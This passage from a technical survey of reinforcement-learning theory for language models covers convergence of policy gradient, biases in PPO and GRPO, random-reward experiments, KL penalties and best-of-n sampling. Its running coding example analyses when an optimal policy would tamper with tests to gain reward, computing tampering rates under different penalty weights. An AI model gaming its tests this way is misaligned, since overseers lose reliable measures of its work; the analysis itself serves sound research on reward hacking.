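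An algorithm can be certain to converge to the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The chance of sampling a worse action forever is the product of its probabilities at each step, which is positive only if the probabilities of choosing any other action have a finite sum. With a rate of 1, those probabilities shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and their sum is infinite, so the algorithm must eventually try something else. If they shrink exponentially, their sum is finite, and the algorithm may sample the worse action forever. A low committal rate does not guarantee convergence to the best action, because an algorithm that never updates its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

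As a result, under mild conditions, an algorithm that commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one cannot both converge faster than 1/t and be certain to find the optimum. Natural policy gradient can do both if it subtracts a baseline that lies between the best reward and the second-best, because sampling a worse action then makes that action less likely. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

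Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why the results of PPO and similar algorithms vary so much with the random seed. They also prove that running natural policy gradient enough times and keeping the best result can make the probability of failure arbitrarily small. For example, if each run has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.1%.

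The explanation for PPO is plausible but incomplete. PPO also clips its updates and subtracts an estimate of average performance, and the algorithm that fails in the proof does neither. When a policy almost always picks the same action, the average is close to that action's reward, so that action's advantage is near zero and further samples hardly reinforce it. We therefore cannot apply the 24% from the two-action example to PPO or GRPO. Even after an algorithm stops reinforcing a bad action, though, it may remain stuck with that action if it no longer samples a better one.

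### In the limit and within a budget

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in bandits, plain policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, provided that no two actions have the same mean reward. Earlier proofs required very small learning rates. The new proof relies on how plain policy gradient multiplies each update to the sampled action's logit by 1−π(a). Updates therefore shrink as the policy becomes more certain, and the algorithm cannot sample only one action forever.

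This guarantee doesn't limit how long convergence takes. Suppose we return to the two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, but use plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 100. Half of all runs will sample the worse action first, which shifts the difference between the logits by 50 and cuts the better action's probability to about 2 × 10⁻²². These runs are certain to sample the better action eventually and converge, but the average wait is at least 5 × 10²¹ steps, so they would be useless in practice.

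*Small steps no more* simulates policy gradient on a problem with four actions, whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. Earlier theory allowed a learning rate of at most about 0.00007 for this problem. With learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs came extremely close to the optimum within a million steps. With a learning rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it, and with 1,000, three were. The runs that succeeded at these higher rates ended much closer to the optimum than those at lower rates. Larger steps therefore speed up the final approach to the optimum but increase the risk of a very long delay before it.

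Even a moderate learning rate can be too high when two actions are nearly tied. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analyzes a problem with two good actions, whose mean rewards differ by a small amount Δ, and several much worse ones. Early in training, both good actions gain probability while the others lose it. But the updates favor whichever good action is ahead, so a small lead caused by random noise in the rewards grows into a large one. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability, one of the good actions has nearly all of it, and it may well be the slightly worse one. In that case, the algorithm still has to learn which of the two is better, starting from a policy that rarely chooses the better one.

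To avoid this, the learning rate has to be of order Δ² or smaller. Lattimore's simulations used a difference of 0.002, for which Δ² is 0.000004. With a larger learning rate, the regret (the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) can grow in proportion to the length of the run. The policy still converges in the limit, but only long after the run ends. The proof treats training as a continuous process, but the simulations with ordinary discrete updates behaved the same way. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves that sufficiently small learning rates also keep regret low with discrete updates.

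*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same split within a single continuous-time model. The policy converges at every fixed learning rate, but the proof that regret grows only logarithmically requires a small one. With a smaller learning rate, it takes more updates to reach the times in the two-action table.

Picking the wrong near-tied action loses at most Δ per step, so this failure affects which policy training finds more than it affects the score. In the coding example, by contrast, a policy stuck on the plateau loses 0.4 per answer.

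Reaching high precision by sampling also takes many samples. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) considers methods that receive only sampled rewards and the matching gradient directions for one policy at a time. In the worst case, the number of samples they need grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the target accuracy, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many samples. Using linked samples from two policies reduces the growth to 1/ε³. These lower bounds apply to a black-box model of learning, and an algorithm that makes fuller use of its recorded trajectories might do better.

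### Shared parameters and true local optima

All the delays described so far eventually end, because a tabular policy can raise one action's logit without raising any other. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee is lost when actions share parameters. In the paper's setup, each action has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights.

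Two problems each have four actions and two weights, w₁ and w₂. Both use exact gradients and the same rewards, and they differ only in that the features of the actions worth 8 and 7 are swapped.

| Reward | Logit in problem A | Logit in problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2w₂ | −2w₂ |
| 8 | −w₁ | w₂ |
| 7 | w₂ | −w₁ |
| 6 | 2w₁ | 2w₁ |

In problem A, policy gradient finds the best action from any starting point, given a suitable learning rate. In problem B, some starting points lead to the action worth 8, and the policy stays there forever. This happens because increasing w₂ raises that action's logit and lowers the best action's logit twice as fast. Once w₂ is large, the best action is far rarer than at least one of the two worst actions. Nearly all the remaining gain then comes from eliminating the two worst actions, which raises w₂ further and makes the best action even rarer. To reach the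 best action, gradient ascent would have to lower w₂ and reduce the return for a while, which it does not do.

Lack of capacity doesn't cause this trap, because the policy class in problem B contains policies arbitrarily close to the optimum. A large negative w₂ would give the best action almost all the probability. Lin and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the weighted sums can reproduce the rewards exactly, and policy gradient still fails from some starting points. A network may therefore be large enough to represent an excellent policy but unable to reach it by following the gradient.

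They also identify conditions that rule out such traps. Some choice of weights must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards, and the differences between the actions' features must point in compatible directions. In problem A, setting both weights to −1 gives the right order, with logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, but no choice of weights does so in problem B. Under these conditions, policy gradient also converges with sampled rewards, and a version of the proof covers any constant learning rate. The conditions depend on the true rewards, so an engineer could not check them before training.

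### What carries over to neural networks

No theorem described here guarantees that PPO or GRPO will find the optimal policy of a neural network. Lin and colleagues leave nonlinear networks and problems with more than one state to future work. A network's features also change during training, so existing traps might disappear and new ones might form.

The mechanism behind plateaus does carry over to language models. They also use a softmax, so rare behavior still gets little reinforcement, even when its advantage is large. Because the parameters are shared, learning to solve one problem may raise the probability of good solutions to many others, which would shorten a plateau. But reinforcing a decent answer may also suppress a better one, as in problem B.

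The limit theorems help little in practice for models of this size. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that training a model on its own answers, weighted by reward, converges to the best action in a softmax bandit. This method is closer to language-model practice, but the proof uses the average update over infinitely many samples. It also assumes finite initial logits, so every action starts with some probability. A language model also gives every possible answer some probability, but a real run samples a limited number of answers and may never include the best one.

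A flat reward curve therefore doesn't show whether training has found the best policy. If a coding model levels off at a return of 0.6, that may be the highest return available, or the model may be on a plateau that would end after millions more updates, or in a local optimum that it would never leave. Training for longer helps only if the model is on a plateau that ends within the remaining budget.

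## Do PPO and GRPO updates follow the true reward gradient?

The convergence theorems assume that updates follow the gradient of the expected return J, either exactly or on average over samples. PPO and GRPO updates depart from that gradient in several ways. Some of the error is noise, which tends to cancel over many updates. The rest is bias, a consistent error that more samples cannot remove.

### One update on eight answers

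For each token, both algorithms use the clipped objective min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. In GRPO, the advantage A of an answer with reward R is (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the successful answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed one gets −0.38.

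On the first gradient step, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when the algorithm reuses the batch. With ε = 0.2, a token in the successful answer that started at a probability of 50% contributes 2.65 to the objective at first and 3.17 once its probability reaches 60%. Above 60%, its contribution is constant, so its gradient is zero. For a token in a failed answer that also started at 50%, the gradient is zero once its probability falls below 40%. If updates to other tokens have moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still moves the probability back.

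These limits apply to single tokens. If ten tokens each reach a ratio of 1.2, the probability of the whole answer can grow by a factor of 6.2. The limits also aren't strict, because a clipped token shares parameters with tokens that still contribute to the gradient, and their updates can move its probability further. A token that starts at 1% stops contributing to the gradient at 1.2%, but these gains compound across batches. At that rate it would reach 50% in 22 batches, if every batch contained successful answers using it.

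Schulman and colleagues saw performance collapse on one robot task without clipping, but small language models may not need clipping. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025) compares GRPO with and without clipping, averaging over three random seeds. Qwen2-Math-1.5B solved 78.4% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training without clipping and 70.3% with it. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 75.4% without clipping and 73.7% with it. Clipping helped on some other tests.

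### Which prompts and answers count most

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a useful comparison because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. It subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. For a group of eight, the advantages are:

| Successes | RLOO: success / failure | GRPO: success / failure | GRPO relative to RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
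| 1 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +0.86 / −0.29 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 2.02 |
| 4 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 1.75 |
| 7 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 2.65 |

Within each group, GRPO's advantages are a positive multiple of RLOO's, so before clipping both methods push the policy in the same direction. But the multiple varies between groups. In groups of eight, it is about 1.5 times as large with one success as with four. In groups of 64, the largest multiple is four times the smallest. This uneven weighting produces the arcsine objective that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived.

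Like GRPO, RLOO gets no signal when all eight answers in a group fail or all eight pass. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups contain no success. RLOO is still unbiased, because the rare groups with a success make up for the others on average. The missing signal is a sampling problem that bigger groups would reduce, whereas the uneven weighting comes from GRPO's formula.

The version of GRPO in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which the true gradient does not do. Each token in a failed 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the downward push of a token in a failed 100-token answer, so GRPO discourages long failures less strongly than short ones.

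### Noisy gradients and a misleading surrogate

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how well practical updates match the true gradient on simulated robots. It studied PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Standard implementations used about 2,000 state-action pairs per update. For a humanoid robot, the study approximated the true gradient with ten million pairs and compared it with estimates from fewer pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

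Gradient estimates from 2,000 pairs matched the true gradient poorly, with a similarity that was sometimes zero or negative. The match got worse during training. The agents still kept improving but remained far below the maximum reward.

Such poor estimates slow learning but still allow progress, because independent errors tend to cancel over many updates. If the noise in each estimate is ten times as large as the true gradient, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.1. The sum of 100 such estimates has a similarity of about 0.7, as long as the true gradient barely changes in the meantime.

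A more serious problem was that steps that raised PPO's surrogate often lowered the true reward later in training, although early on they raised both. When Ilyas and colleagues used several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's steps matched the true reward much better, but PPO's still pointed toward lower reward, so noise alone cannot explain PPO's mismatch. The experiments used three robot tasks and small networks, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller in language models.

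Later work has found that noise still matters. Fan and Farina lowered PPO's exploitability by averaging over possible later actions instead of using sampled ones. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) computed exact gradients for a bandit with 100 actions, only one of them correct. GRPO's updates became increasingly misaligned with the exact gradient as the policy concentrated on the correct action, and its error stalled at around 1%.

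### The missing discount factor

In games and robotics, agents usually discount rewards by a factor γ per step. The gradient of the discounted return is

∇J = E[ Σ_t γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where Q is the expected discounted reward from step t onward. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^t gives step 500 a weight of only 0.7%. An agent that followed this formula exactly would learn very little about the later parts of a long episode.

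*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omit the factor γ^t, and only one of the original papers mentions the omission.

Nota and Thomas proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, so an algorithm using it may not be climbing any objective, even an altered one. In their example, an agent earns a point only if it makes two correct choices in a row, which it does with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The update changes the logits for these choices in proportion to γ·p₁(1−p₁)·p₂ and p₁·p₂(1−p₂). If both expressions were slopes of the same function, changing the second logit would affect the first slope as much as changing the first logit affects the second slope. The two effects differ by a factor of γ, so no such function exists unless γ = 1.

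The update still raises both probabilities in this example, as it should. In another example, it drives the policy toward the worst possible total reward. One parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. Always choosing A gives rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing B gives −1, +2 and −100. With γ = 0, the agent judges each choice only by its immediate reward. The correct gradient counts only the first choice, where A is better by 2 points, so it favors A. The update omits the factor γ^t and therefore gives the second choice equal weight. B is better there by 4 points, so the update always favors B, and the policy approaches a total of −99.

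A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 when episodes are long. They acknowledge that methods that omit the γᵗ factor work well in practice, and consider why they do an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, since researchers often care about that return.

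This bias disappears in language-model training without discounting, because γ^t is then always 1. The proof also does not apply to a single PPO batch, because its surrogate is an ordinary function with a gradient.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards offer a simple test for bias. If a coin toss determines the reward for each answer, every policy has an expected return of 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. An unbiased method may drift by chance in a single run, but it should not drift in any particular direction on average.

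*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer by 24.1, and rewarding at random by 21.4. The expected return under random rewards was 0.5 whatever the model did, so none of the gain from them was progress on the training objective.

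Much of the improvement came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training on random rewards increased the share of answers with code to about 96%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The Llama and OLMo models in the study had no such useful habit, and random rewards usually gave them little improvement or made them worse.

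Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points before clipping zeroes its gradient, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. A token above 83% never reaches the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping could therefore favor common behavior even when rewards contain no information. To test this, the team turned clipping off in some runs. In others, they used each batch for only one update, which prevents clipping by keeping every probability ratio at 1. Neither change produced reliable gains over 650 steps. But results without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some of those runs also reached high accuracy.

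In an online research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same type of model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed roughly flat under RLOO and REBEL (a method related to natural policy gradient) but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another, an inconsistency that could be noise. The stronger evidence of bias comes from a bandit with two equally good actions, where GRPO favored whichever action was more likely at the start and plain policy gradient did not.

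A bias that appears in a bandit may still be too small to explain a gain of 21 points. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) bounded the effect of clipping and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, although it does make the model's output less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to accurate models because these models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

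The gains may also come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them to test problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

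However, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from after some further training on more specialized data. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later version, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average and the earlier version's by 2.9. When they came from the earlier version, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. The two versions learned different amounts from the same data, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot fully explain the gains.

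Single runs can be very misleading. In the condition with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run went from 13.5% to 80%. The starting score can also be misleading. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported RL gains, including those of Shao and colleagues, depend on incorrectly low baseline scores. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

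These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping and noise could both move the policy, while the model's existing tendencies and memorized problems could determine whether that movement improves its test score. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is following the gradient of its reward. GRPO probably has some bias toward behavior that is already common, but the size of that bias in ordinary language-model training is uncertain.

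### Learning from data that keeps changing

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn during training. In RL, each update changes the policy and therefore the data in the next batch, whereas the dataset in supervised learning is usually fixed. The changing data may cause this loss of plasticity, which Berseth suspected in deeper networks. For example, some units may start outputting zero for every input. In common network designs, the gradient through such a unit is also zero, so ordinary updates to its incoming weights cannot make it active again. Weights may also grow so large that an update of a given size has little effect.

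Primacy bias is a related tendency to overfit to the earliest experience. An agent that trains many times on its first few episodes may develop features that suit only those episodes, and then learn poorly from better episodes later. Reusing data more often increases this risk. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, which limits direct overfitting to old data, but its early updates still influence which actions it samples later.

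Both problems would contribute to the learning gap. One way to detect them is to train a fresh network on the same data. If the fresh network learns more, the old network's condition is a likely cause. Berseth's finding that deeper networks had larger gaps is only weak evidence of either problem without such a comparison, since deeper networks can be harder to train for other reasons.

Mao and colleagues ran a similar paired experiment, in which two networks learned from identical data and the one with more prior training learned more. Further training does not always make a network less able to learn, and the right kind of data can make later RL more effective.

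### A different rule for the same samples

If two update rules receive the same number of samples and one reaches a much higher reward, the weaker rule has left reward unclaimed. Kaddour made this comparison with Target Policy Optimization (TPO). TPO starts with the old policy's probabilities for the sampled answers, rescaled so that they sum to 1 within the group. It then calculates a target share q for each answer:

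q_i ∝ p_i · exp(A_i)

Here p_i is the answer's rescaled probability and A_i is the same standardized score that GRPO uses. TPO trains the policy to match the target shares. In the group of eight with one success, the target raises the successful answer's share from 12.5% to 75% if all the answers were equally likely. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the target and is zero once the policy matches it.

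In one test, the model had to reproduce a sequence of binary tokens in reverse and was rewarded only if every token was correct. A random 10-token answer is correct about once in a thousand attempts. The table gives the share of incorrect sequences after training, averaged over 20 seeds.

| Sequence length | TPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
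| 9 | 6.1% | 30.0% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 50.4% | over 95% |

TPO and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt in these runs, while PPO sampled one. In a separate comparison where all three methods sampled the same number of answers, the error rates at length 10 were 19.0% for TPO, 48.7% for GRPO and still over 95% for PPO. Kaddour also tested a version of TPO that kept the groups and standardized scores but went back to weighting each answer's gradient by its score. The error at length 10 rose above 99%, so TPO's advantage depends on fitting the target and not just on the scores.

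The pattern was similar in two language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended at about 85% to 87%. On a graph-coloring task, both models scored about 0.96 with TPO. With GRPO, the smaller model scored about 0.81 and the larger one stayed near zero for 300 steps. The graph-coloring scores come from training problems, so they measure how well each method optimized its reward, not how well the models would do on new problems.

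TPO's success does not come from following the true gradient more closely across prompts. Kaddour derived how much weight different methods give to a prompt with one correct answer out of ten, given the exact probabilities. In the next table, the plain policy gradient is the true gradient of average reward, and only the relative sizes within a column matter.

| Current chance of success | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | TPO |
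|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The true gradient and GRPO both give a prompt with a 90% success rate nine times the weight of one with a 10% success rate. TPO gives them similar weights, which leaves more of each update for hard prompts. The true gradient is the steepest way to raise average reward right now, but it puts so little weight on rare successes that following it can be a slow way to reach the maximum, so departing from it can help.

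Some of GRPO's shortfall was due to its settings. With 32 answers per prompt and sequences of length 8, its error fell from 37.6% with two passes over each batch to 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% for every number of passes tested, so it needed less tuning. It is unknown whether TPO's advantage lasts in much larger models.

TPO has the same problem as GRPO when no answer in a group succeeds. At the start of these length-8 runs, about 90% of groups had no success, and at first TPO learned nothing from them.

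## How do KL penalties and entropy bonuses change the optimum?

Noise and bias in the updates can keep a policy away from the optimum of its objective. A penalty moves the optimum itself. The usual objective in training from human feedback is:

G(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy π produces. This objective has a closed-form optimum, unlike most RL objectives.

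### The reweighted reference policy

Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes G in proportion to the difference between the two answers' values of r − β · ln(π/π_ref). At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for π gives a formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

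π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a hard limit on the KL divergence leads to an optimum of the same form, except that the limit determines β.

In the coding example, the rewards are 0.6 for honest solutions, 0.3 for careless ones and 1.0 for tampering. With the starting policy as the reference, the optimum depends on β as follows.

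| β | Honest | Careless | Tampering | Mean coded reward | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 69.99% | 0.01% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 65.7% | 34.2% | 0.16% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 50.0% | 0.3% | 49.7% | 0.80 | 4.47 |
| 0.02 | under 0.001% | about 0% | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 9.21 |

At β = 0.1, a perfect optimizer would tamper in about one answer in 62. Its coded reward would be 0.58, slightly less than the 0.6 of a model that always wrote honest solutions. Interpreting an observed rate of hacking therefore requires knowing the penalty as well as the reward.

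The change from rare to dominant tampering is abrupt because β appears in an exponent. At the optimum, the ratio of tampering to honest solutions is its starting value, 1 to 3,000, multiplied by exp(0.4/β). The two are equally common when β = 0.4/ln(3,000), or about 0.05. If tampering were a hundred times rarer at the start, this threshold would fall only to about 0.03. A low starting probability therefore gives some protection when the penalty is strong, but a modest cut in β removes that protection.

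### An exact distance from the argmax

The formula also gives the shortfall of every other policy. Rearranging it gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. When we substitute this into G, the reference policy cancels:

G(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum and its value is β · ln Z. The suboptimality gap of any policy is then:

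G(π*) − G(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states this identity as a special case of an older result. The identity gives "distance from the argmax" an exact meaning, since the gap in value and the distance between the two policies differ only by the factor β.

With a KL penalty, a policy that scores close to the maximum must also behave like the optimal policy, provided the gap between their scores is small relative to the penalty's weight, β. If β = 0.1 and the gap is 0.001, the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.01, and Pinsker's inequality implies that no behavior can differ in frequency by more than about 7 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the same gap allows differences of up to 71 points. Without the penalty, a policy can score close to the maximum and share no actions with the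 optimal policy. Several policies may even tie for the maximum, in which case the gap does not determine which one training reaches.

At β = 0.1, the optimum in the coding example has a penalized value of 0.492. Always writing honest solutions scores 0.480, and the starting policy scores 0.390. Always tampering maximizes the coded reward but scores only 0.079, much less than the starting policy, because its KL divergence from that policy is 9.2 and the penalty subtracts 0.92 from its reward.

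The penalty also reduces how much an optimizer loses by never discovering tampering. Without a penalty, the best policy that never tampers falls short of the optimum by 0.4. With one, it falls short of the penalized optimum by 0.24 at β = 0.02, 0.034 at β = 0.05 and 0.0016 at β = 0.1. An algorithm that explores poorly can therefore get very close to the optimum at one value of β and stay far from it at another.

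Measuring this distance for a language model is harder. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing one token from π* requires a sum over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for long answers. Z could instead be estimated by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy, but in the coding example at β = 0.02, nearly all of Z comes from tampering, and a thousand samples would probably contain none. The estimated optimum would then be too low by about 0.24, which equals what the policy loses by never tampering.

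Tang and colleagues use a condition that does not involve Z. At the optimum, r − β · ln(π/π_ref) is the same for every answer to a prompt. With β = 0.1, this quantity equals 0.492 for all three kinds of answer in the coding example. If it varies among sampled answers, the policy is not optimal, but equal values give no information about unsampled answers.

They built a training algorithm on this condition and compared it with ordinary penalized policy gradient on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both methods have the same optimum, and both used mathematics problems with β = 0.001. After the same number of updates, the new algorithm had improved test performance by 7% and policy gradient had improved it by 4%. At least one method must therefore have stopped short of their shared optimum, although each result averages only two runs.

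### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward r. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every answer the same probability. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), regardless of its starting probability.

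The choice between a KL penalty and an entropy bonus makes a large difference to rare behavior. If we count the three kinds of answer as three actions, the optimal policy tampers 98% of the time under an entropy bonus with weight 0.1, compared with 1.6% under a KL penalty of the same weight, because the bonus encourages rare actions while the penalty discourages them.

Real answers are strings of tokens, and most strings are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. If a passing answer earns 1, a failing answer earns 0, and the entropy bonus applies to whole answers with α = 0.01, the optimum makes each passing string e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, times as likely as each failing string. The optimum is still mostly gibberish unless more than about one random string in 10^43 passes, so an engineer who uses such a bonus is relying on training not to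 reach the optimum.

A bonus that stays in the objective until the end of training shifts the optimum, which can lower reward. If the engineer removes the bonus during training, the final objective is the original reward, and the bonus affects only how training gets there. In the three-action version of the coding example, the optimal policy with α = 1 tampers 46% of the time. A run that reached this policy before the engineer removed the bonus would then move quickly to constant tampering and avoid the long plateau near 0.6, so a temporary bonus can raise reward.

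A policy may be trained with an entropy bonus but evaluated without it. Rudolph and colleagues, for example, trained PPO with the bonus in games with hidden information but measured exploitability without it. Part of the remaining exploitability may therefore come from the bonus changing the objective, rather than from PPO failing to optimize it.

### How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

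Two training methods can stop at different KL divergences from the reference policy, so their rewards alone do not show which is the better optimizer. A fairer comparison plots expected reward against KL divergence. The highest achievable reward at each KL divergence forms a frontier, which the reweighted policies π* trace as β varies.

The gap identity limits how high this frontier can rise. Because a gap is never negative, every policy satisfies E[r] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · ln Z, for every positive β. Suppose the reference policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Then β · ln Z is at most the reference's mean reward plus σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the bound tightest gives:

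reward gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

Improving the mean reward by σ therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5, and improving it by 3σ requires at least 4.5. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed. If those rewards have heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself, which allows larger improvements. For normally distributed rewards, the reweighted policy meets the square-root bound exactly.

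### Best-of-n as a benchmark

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes no parameters, so any trained policy that gets less reward at the same KL divergence has fallen short of what was possible.

Researchers long calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. The derivation uses u, the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties and each answer is very unlikely, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, which is ln n − (n−1)/n.

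Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. In their counterexample, two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1. Best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. This condition is plausible for long answers with finely graded scores, but not for pass/fail rewards, where many answers tie.

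The factor n · u^(n−1) also explains why best-of-n works so well. It equals n · exp((n−1) · ln u), so best-of-n is exactly the reweighted optimum for a reward of ln u and a penalty of β = 1/(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes this as an equivalence between best-of-n and RL on a transformed reward. The transformation preserves the ranking of the answers, so best-of-n does particularly well on win rate, the chance that its answer beats one from the reference policy. Without ties, the win rate is n/(n+1). For n = 4, this is 80% at a KL divergence of 0.636, and the lowest KL divergence at which any policy can reach 80% is 0.617.

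For the original reward, the evidence is more mixed. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the KL-constrained optimum in a simplified model as answers get longer, and Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers where best-of-n stays well below that optimum until n is about 50.

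A policy can also lie close to the frontier and still behave differently from the optimum. Suppose best-of-160 ranks the three kinds of coding answer by their mean rewards. It tampers 1.6% of the time and has a mean reward of 0.606. Its KL divergence is 1.25, while the standard formula gives 4.08. The best policy with the same KL divergence of 1.25 tampers about 6% of the time, but its mean reward is only slightly higher, at 0.611.

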